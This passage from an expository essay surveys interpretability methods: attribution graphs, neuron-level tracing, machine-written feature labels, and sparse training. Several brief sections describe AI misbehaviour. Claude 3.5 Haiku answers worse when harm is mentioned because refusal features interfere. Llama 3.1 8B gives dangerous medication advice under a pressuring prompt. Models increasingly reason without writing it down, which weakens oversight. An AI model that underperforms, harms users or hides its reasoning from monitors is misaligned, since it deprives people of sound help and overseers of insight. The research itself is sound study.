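To correct these mistakes for a particular prompt, they run the original model, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at each layer and position, and add these differences back as fixed numbers called error nodes. They also copy the attention weights and layer normalisation divisors from the original run and freeze them. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same logits as the original.

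Freezing these quantities also makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions, each of which is one edge of the graph. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 3.5. Feature A contributes 3, feature B contributes 2 and an error node contributes 1, so the input is 6 and the feature is on. Silencing A would reduce the input to 3 and switch the feature off, while silencing B would reduce it to 4 and leave the feature on.

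Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program estimates how much each node influences the output along all possible paths and prunes the weakest nodes. The table shows the effect of pruning on the graph for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. Error nodes and pruned nodes lower the score.

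| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, the researchers label each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by raising or lowering the activations of a group of features in that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

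### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

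The graph contained both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which activated a group that raises the logit for "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals, and this group also fed into the "Austin" group. Another path led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group for capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the group for capitals in general, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

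In the most informative test, the researchers took features for California from a prompt about Oakland. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so the later part of the model must use the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes the new features had to be activated more strongly.

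This is a causal chain by Woodward's standard. The Texas features depend on Dallas, the answer depends on the Texas features, and the researchers tested both links in the model itself. The shortcut is only a second route to the same answer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, but they had more reason than anyone to give a higher one. They describe their published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

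Part of the loss comes from the transcoder. Its error in imitating the feed-forward networks averaged 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. Adding features reduced the error in both models, so a larger transcoder would probably do better, but it would need more computing power.

An error node has no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use a second measure, the replacement score, for the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. In one example it was 0.61, so nearly two fifths of the influence came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score fell to 0.37.

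Because attention is frozen, the graph includes the information that a head moves from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by changing where heads attended.

For some behaviours, a graph with frozen attention leaves out the most important step. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Features that detected harm interacted with refusal features to make certain attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Inhibiting a single refusal feature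 raised accuracy to 93 per cent. A graph with frozen attention could show that the correct answer had failed to reach the output, but not that the mention of harm was the reason.

In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that addresses this gap. It explains attention patterns in terms of the features that interact to produce them, and adds this information to attribution graphs.

### Whether the chain belongs to the model

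The corrected replacement gives the right output because the researchers added whatever was missing, so its accuracy on the prompt is no evidence that it works the way the original does. Suppose a layer squares its input, while the transcoder has learned to double it. For an input of 3, the layer gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error node is 3 and the corrected output is also 9. If the input rises to 4, the layer gives 16, but the error node stays at 3, so the replacement gives 8 + 3 = 11. A causal explanation has to predict the effect of changing the input correctly, and this replacement does not.

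Interventions on the original model show how often this goes wrong. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over the following layers. Predictions about nearby features are therefore more trustworthy than those about distant ones.

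Some of the tests are weaker than they look. The researchers usually hold a range of layers at their altered values to avoid counting an effect twice. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the direct effects within this range must agree with the graph and so are not evidence for it. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento. Setting a transcoder feature to a negative value may also put the model in a state that no text would produce, because these features are never negative in normal use.

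An addition problem shows that the predictions can be right about which digit will change but wrong about its new value. The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate routes for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph implied. The model seemed to have added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

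The type of transcoder also affects the chain that researchers find. For a prompt that asks which country goes with Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. On Woodward's account, a description can leave out intermediate variables and still be correct. But the cross-layer graph also left out an interaction that Ameisen and colleagues saw, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph describes the wrong mechanism.

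A chain in an attribution graph counts as part of the model's computation only to the extent that interventions on the model confirm it. Interventions have confirmed the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but researchers have never tested most of the thousands of other edges in a typical graph this way.

### Tracing through the model's own neurons

Researchers could avoid the replacement's errors by tracing causes through the model's own neurons. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are more usable for this than most researchers had thought, although superposition had seemed to rule it out.

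Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, build on their earlier paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that circuits made of neurons need not be much larger than circuits made of learned features. Their method runs the original model unchanged and then works backwards from its most likely next tokens, giving each neuron a score:

score = the neuron's activation × how fast the output rises as that activation rises

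They keep the neurons whose scores exceed a threshold of 0.5 per cent of the total for the top five tokens. The method uses no transcoder and so has no error node, but the scores are still approximations because the calculation treats attention and other non-linear steps as fixed. The results need the same checks by intervention.

On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons into 64 clusters and switched them off one cluster at a time. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off a cluster for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4 per cent probability, as if it had stopped after the first step. Most of the other clusters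 made little difference when switched off. Researchers have therefore found the same two steps in different models, using methods that divide the computation in different ways.

Two reports from the interpretability company Goodfire go further. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then examined which neurons drove each neuron and which used its output, and found that most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

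They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model could use these descriptions to judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

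*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. The circuit that introduced the idea, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019, seemed to spread a car feature into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

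Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on how broad a single job can be. For example, "boats" and "the Titanic" might be one job or two. But if the hypothesis is right, researchers no longer have to choose between variables they can set precisely and variables people can interpret, because neurons would be both.

### Labels written by machines

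Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a person needs one to two hours to label and group the nodes of an attribution graph. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature based on the tokens it promoted and five texts that activated it, then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a fuller one.

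They tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using graphs from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the questions. Suppressing these groups in Gemma made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had found.

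When labelling takes little effort, researchers can also look for mechanisms they had not thought of. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and another model picked ten for them to inspect. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been preparing to name a river.

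Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by what they do rather than by their descriptions. For each neuron, they calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. A program then grouped neurons that were similar in both respects. One language model described each group, and a second tried to predict the group's contributions from the description alone. On hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the model's descriptions of what activated a group scored about the same as an expert's (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). Its descriptions of the group's effect on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's.

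What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does, and this can mislead both people and machines. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 compares two features that were both active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to texts about green and promoted words for green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to features for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

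They then collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each set changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
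| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was hardly better than chance when it was based on the information that researchers normally use to label features. Knowing a feature's connections helped only modestly. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence of what a feature causes, and anyone who reads a graph by its labels should confirm the important ones by intervention. The result does not mean that most labels are wrong, because there were only ten sets and they were deliberately difficult.

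### The largest models traced so far

Researchers have taken these methods to much larger models than GPT-2, but the depth of the explanation generally falls as the models grow.

| Model | Parameters | What researchers have explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 billion | Machine-labelled graphs for more than 1,000 prompts |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Neuron circuits for several tasks, with interventions |
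| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | A repeat of the Llama analyses |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Heads that choose an answer's letter, in part |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Graphs for selected behaviours, with interventions |
| Kimi K3 | Trillions | Roles of individual neurons |

Chinchilla seems to be the largest model of known size in which anyone has traced a particular behaviour, though only partially. Cammarata reports that the neurons of Kimi K3 are about as easy to interpret as those of Qwen3-32B, which removes one reason to expect tracing to fail in a model of Kimi K3's size. But interpreting neurons does not by itself explain how they together produce an answer.

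An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the more ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. Such a description would naturally start with the weights that connect features, but many of these weights join features that are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues study the problem in a single-layer transformer, so a complete description of a commercial model is still distant.

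General descriptions of a narrow task are more feasible. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Researchers' priorities are part of the reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but has moved over the past year towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the urgency of present safety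 problems, so it is not an admission that tracing large models is impossible. But it does mean that one of the best-equipped teams is putting less effort into finding out whether large models can be traced.

### Answers thousands of tokens long

A graph explains the logits for one token, given all the text before it. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Labelling a graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A machine could label them all for $50 to $600 at the prices Patel and colleagues paid for short prompts and a small model. But graphs grow with the length of the text, and someone would still have to connect the graphs for different tokens.

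A single graph can trace a word to causes several tokens earlier. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for the last word led back to features for "rabbit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

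That graph treats the words between the line break and "rabbit" as given. Lindsey and colleagues found that the planned word had influenced these words too, but they had to analyse an earlier word in the line separately to show it. In a proof of several pages, an early decision could affect the conclusion through hundreds of such intermediate words.

Researchers do not have to explain every token, however, if they can find the point that determines the outcome. Arora and colleagues did this with a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left, cannot remember which to take next, and calls the model's earlier advice "ridiculous". The researchers traced the model's state at the last token before its reply, for this prompt and more than 150 variants. They then changed one cluster of neurons at a time and let the model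 write 50 complete replies.

With no clusters altered, 28 per cent of the replies were harmful. Switching off a cluster that responded to the word "pills" raised the share to 88 per cent, though about a fifth of the replies were also incoherent. Doubling the activations of a cluster that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. One token's circuit thus helped to explain the character of whole replies. Switching off a cluster labelled "urgent medication reminders" eliminated the harmful replies, but Arora and colleagues think that this cluster was responsible for following instructions in general, so its label may be misleading.

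This approach works best when the decision comes early and the researcher knows where to look. In a long chain of reasoning, the model might change course several times, and the relevant information may be far away in the text. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activity of Llama's neurons only in the first three layers.

Another way to cope with length is to summarise a whole reply. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 notes that even short conversations can contain thousands to millions of feature activations. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. In one example, a model wrongly claimed that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The ordinary features that responded most strongly concerned digits and arithmetic,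 while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. Because averaging discards the order of events, these features can help researchers decide where to look for a causal chain, but they cannot show the chain itself.

Lindsey warns that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable alternative to tracing, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tracing is therefore both more necessary and more difficult in larger models. Nobody seems to have published a causal chain that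 runs from a question, through thousands of tokens of reasoning, to the answer.

### Whether a person has to follow every link

The graphs seem to support Grimsley and colleagues' second argument, that people cannot keep track of so many causal relations. A pruned graph for a single token often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues say is too much to interpret all at once. Nobody could explain "Austin" if that meant holding all of them in mind.

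We cannot conclude that a behaviour is beyond explanation just from the number of edges or parameters. People can follow the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and it correctly predicts what happens when someone replaces Texas with California. Similarly, a driver's speed can explain a crash to someone who knows nothing about the thousands of parts in the engine.

Pruning alone is a poor way to reduce that number. In the acronym example, the graph with 27 nodes was small enough to study, but its completeness was only 0.58. Grouping keeps more of the computation, but it relies on someone's judgement of which differences matter. People can follow the simplified diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues drew, but the researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because they omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

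Some behaviours may also have no short explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by combining several rough methods, and almost none of its features represent the full answer until the last layers. A person can understand each method with the help of a plot, but there may be no equally short account of how a model writes a legal argument.

A program can go through every node of every graph without the limits of human memory. Arora and colleagues think that language models will be essential even if researchers fully work out how a network operates, because someone still has to put the result into words. A person who receives this summary needs a reason to trust it, and interventions can provide one without the person having to read the whole graph. To test the claim that a cluster stands for Dallas and Texas, anyone can switch the cluster off and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely.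 This tests what the summary includes, but not whether it has left out something important.

The argument about comprehension concerns people, but the scores for these descriptions come from language models. Patel and colleagues measured whether a model could match features and texts to a group's description, and Arora and colleagues measured whether a model could predict a group's behaviour from that description. A more direct test would show people an attribution graph and ask them to predict the result of an intervention they had not seen. If they did no better than people without the graph, the graph would not have explained the model to them, even if it was accurate.

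## Training models that are easier to trace

The methods so far search an existing model for parts that researchers can both change and understand. If existing models seem too entangled for this, researchers can train a different kind of model instead. They can already set any activation exactly, and they hope that the parts they can set in a purpose-built model will also be recognisable and have few enough connections for a person to follow.

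### Holding most weights at zero

To make models easier to trace, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). A zero weight removes a connection, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places.

Training starts from an ordinary dense model, in which nearly every weight is non-zero. After each training step, the program keeps the values furthest from zero in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls to a chosen level over roughly the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if a later step moves it far enough from zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

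Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks that make the model choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. To extract the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch. A node here is very small: one neuron, one number in an attention head's vectors, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to reduce this sum:

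task error + k × number of nodes left on

The constant k sets the strength of the preference for smaller circuits. The researchers kept the smallest circuit that reached a fixed error, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

The simplest circuit they describe closes a string. A piece of Python text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in three steps:

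1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward network respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. Its query at the last token is practically constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. It therefore copies a positive or a negative number to the last token, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

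A second circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but in 40 tokens they average only 0.05. The complete model did fail on such lists. They also made it close two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand. In both cases, the circuit allowed them to predict correctly how the whole model would behave, which is better evidence than a high score for the circuit alone.

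Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task. But the circuits quickly become complicated. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day.

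### Whether the small circuits belong to the model

Pruning may select a combination of nodes that gives the right answers by a method the full model never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. But Drori also found several ways the circuits misrepresented the models.

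One test used a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, which used "he" and "she". In another case, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but evenly to all the words in the pruned circuit.

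The most telling test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only Mia's name to predict the pronoun of the opposite gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 of the resulting circuits met the target. Many of these assigned almost no probability to the right answer when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts.

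Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. The string-closing circuit may therefore be right, especially since Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of its nodes by activation patching. The 16-fold difference is less certain because it comes from comparing the sizes of pruned circuits, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a stricter pruning method.

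Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For example, if removing a weight raises the prediction error from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it under the rule lowers the error to 2.02, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75 per cent and apply to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25 per cent.

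On new text, rules for when a weight matters reliably passed for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6 per cent of those from one of Drori's. The figure was 1.5 per cent for Drori's dense model of the same design and 0.4 per cent for a small dense model from the Pythia family. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual parts easier to describe, even if the pruning is flawed. But most of the sampled non-zero weights had no rule that passed, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes.

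### Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which trains a network to implement an algorithm the researcher has chosen. Sparse training, by contrast, does not specify the algorithm. In a reversal of distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses where the network should store a variable, and interchange intervention training changes the weights until the variable is there.

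In the network that adds three numbers, for example, the researcher decides that certain neurons should hold the sum of the first two. During training, the program makes the same swaps that researchers use to test an algorithm. If the algorithm predicts 14 after a swap and the network outputs 12, the program adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to 14. Training reduces two errors together:

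total error = error on ordinary inputs + error on swaps

If the second error is zero for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) points out. This follows from the definition, because the network is trained on the same test that defines causal abstraction. However, nobody can check every swap in a language model, and the steps between the chosen variables remain unexplained.

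The method also needs an algorithm to impose, which is realistic for narrow tasks. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (2022) used it to make models represent single letters even though they read text in fragments, for tasks such as reversing and unscrambling words. The glucose study used a causal diagram for people with type 1 diabetes. It includes a warning that the results can depend on which parts of the network the researcher assigns to which variables. Nobody has a causal diagram for most of what a general language model does.

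Researchers can apply this training to an existing model. *pyvene* (2024), which presents a software library for interventions, includes an example at layer 8 of GPT-2. But the training changes the model's weights, so the resulting explanation is true of the altered model and may be false of the original.

### Limiting what is active at once

Feature-sparse training lets only a few neurons or features be active at any moment, though connections can stay dense. An attempt from 2022 used an activation function that made strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer. As a result, more neurons each represented a single recognisable thing. However, Barez and colleagues recount that the weak activations still mixed many features together, and that layer normalisation then scaled them back up.

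More recent designs set the weak activations to exactly zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward network to be active at a time. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to judge whether each neuron would respond to new passages. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent when it judged neurons from a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

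The circuits were small too. The model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and it kept 95 per cent of its original probability for that word when all but 11 of its feed-forward neurons were set to zero. Removing those 11 instead left only 20 per cent. The median circuit for 15 more prompts had 12 neurons. Drori's worry applies here as well, because this search also looks for a few neurons that give the right answer when the rest are removed.

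Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, built a much larger feature-sparse model, the ParityTransformer. Before each feed-forward network, the model rewrites the incoming vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large fixed set. Storing a learned set for every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes each direction from its index number as needed. The feed-forward network receives only this combination, so it cannot use any information the combination leaves out.

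On three well-known tasks, Mack and colleagues could reverse the ParityTransformer's answers by changing fewer features than they needed with a sparse autoencoder trained on a dense model. The advantage was smallest for the sentences about Mary and John, which depend mostly on attention, and attention in this model is not sparse. However, the ParityTransformer's features were harder to describe. Machine-written descriptions of them scored about 0.80, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

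Training can also make attention sparse, which the ParityTransformer does not do. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes an existing model's attention heads attend to fewer tokens without making the model worse at predicting text. According to Barez and colleagues, sparser attention leaves fewer components between one feature and the next, which makes attribution graphs easier to analyse. The rest of the model stays as entangled as before.

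### Size and cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fast at multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save almost no work. The researchers think weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, and they do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

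| What is sparse | Largest model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model |
| Active features | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times that of a dense model |

These seem to be the largest models of each kind that anyone has trained to be interpretable. Weight-sparse training has become only a little more efficient. Drori's version of the code ran about three times faster than OpenAI's, but Barez and colleagues still put the practical limit at tens of millions of non-zero weights.

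Feature-sparse training takes much less compute, though the estimate comes from an easy comparison. The largest ParityTransformer was trained on 20 billion tokens to match a dense model trained on 3 billion, which is very little text for a model of that size. The ratio might be better or worse against a dense model trained on a normal amount of text.

It is also possible to make an existing model's weights sparse afterwards. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each table of weights W by the product of two sparse tables:

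W ≈ A × B

Each number computed between A and B depends on only a few inputs and affects only a few outputs, so researchers can use it as a node in a circuit. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward tables in GPT-2 small. Small errors from the replacements added up, and the model's prediction error was 3.90. Training the non-zero values further lowered it to 3.44. This is nearly the same as the 3.45 reached by a model that had equally many non-zero weights but was pretrained to be sparse. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while the sparse pretraining used 2.9 billion.

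This removes most of the cost of training, but the second stage rewarded the converted model for predicting text, not for computing things the way GPT-2 does, so its computations may have drifted from GPT-2's. In Qwen3.5-27B, a current model, Yan and colleagues have replaced only one table.

### From a sparse model to one already in use

A circuit found in a purpose-built model explains how that model produces an answer, but another model could give the same answer for different reasons. A company that wants to know why its chatbot gave a dangerous answer therefore needs an explanation of the chatbot itself.

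Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. Tokens that were hard for a sparse model to predict were usually hard for a dense one, and the correlation was about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can make the same mistakes by different mechanisms, so these results justify looking for a shared circuit but don't show that one exists.

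Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that connect it directly to a dense model. Before each attention layer and each feed-forward network, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's output in mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

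They tested the bridges twice on a dense model with four layers. In the first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

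These tests show that a meaningful change in the sparse model can steer the dense one. Preserving causal structure is a stronger requirement, because if researchers change any variable in the sparse circuit and make the translated change in the dense model, every later variable in the circuit should change in the same way in both. Gao and colleagues changed two hand-picked signals and looked only at the final output. As Wang and Veitch found with truthfulness, edits in many different places can produce the same output.

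The training does not guarantee the stronger property either. A four-layer model has eight attention and feed-forward stages, and each could come from either model, which gives 256 possible mixtures, but the training used only those that cross from one model to the other once. A bridged sparse model is therefore, like a transcoder's replacement model, a hypothesis about the original that still needs testing link by link. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest saving effort by bridging only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

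A second model may also be less necessary than they assumed, because Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons of ordinary language models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside of the approach, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

Purpose-built models can still help researchers study dense ones, because the usual tools can be tested on them against known answers. In the model trained on children's stories, Korznikov and colleagues knew exactly which vector each neuron added to the residual stream. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the right number of features, and compared the learned vectors with the real ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. Anthropic's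 attribution graphs rely on transcoders, and even in this tiny model the transcoder recovered the true vectors only approximately.

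## Explanations that do not trace causes through the model

Grimsley and colleagues advise researchers to "disentangle explainability from cause-tracking" and to look for explanations of language models that work without citing causes. They recommend mathematical, structural-model and minimal-model explanations, which philosophers have developed mainly for physics and biology. Such explanations deserve attention even if researchers can trace causes through a model, because some questions about the model have better answers than a causal chain.

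### The bridges of Königsberg

In 1735, the city of Königsberg had seven bridges linking four areas of land, and no walk could cross each bridge exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler explained why. A walker who enters an area by one bridge has to leave it by another, so every area except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four areas had an odd number, one with five bridges and the others with three each.

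In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) argues that this explanation is not causal. If the walkers had failed because someone was shooting at them, the shooting would causally explain their failure. But with the bridges laid out as they were, no change to the walkers or to the forces acting on them would have let them succeed. On Lange's view, a mathematical explanation shows that an outcome was more necessary than any causal law could make it. Such an explanation may mention causes, but its explanatory power does not come from them.

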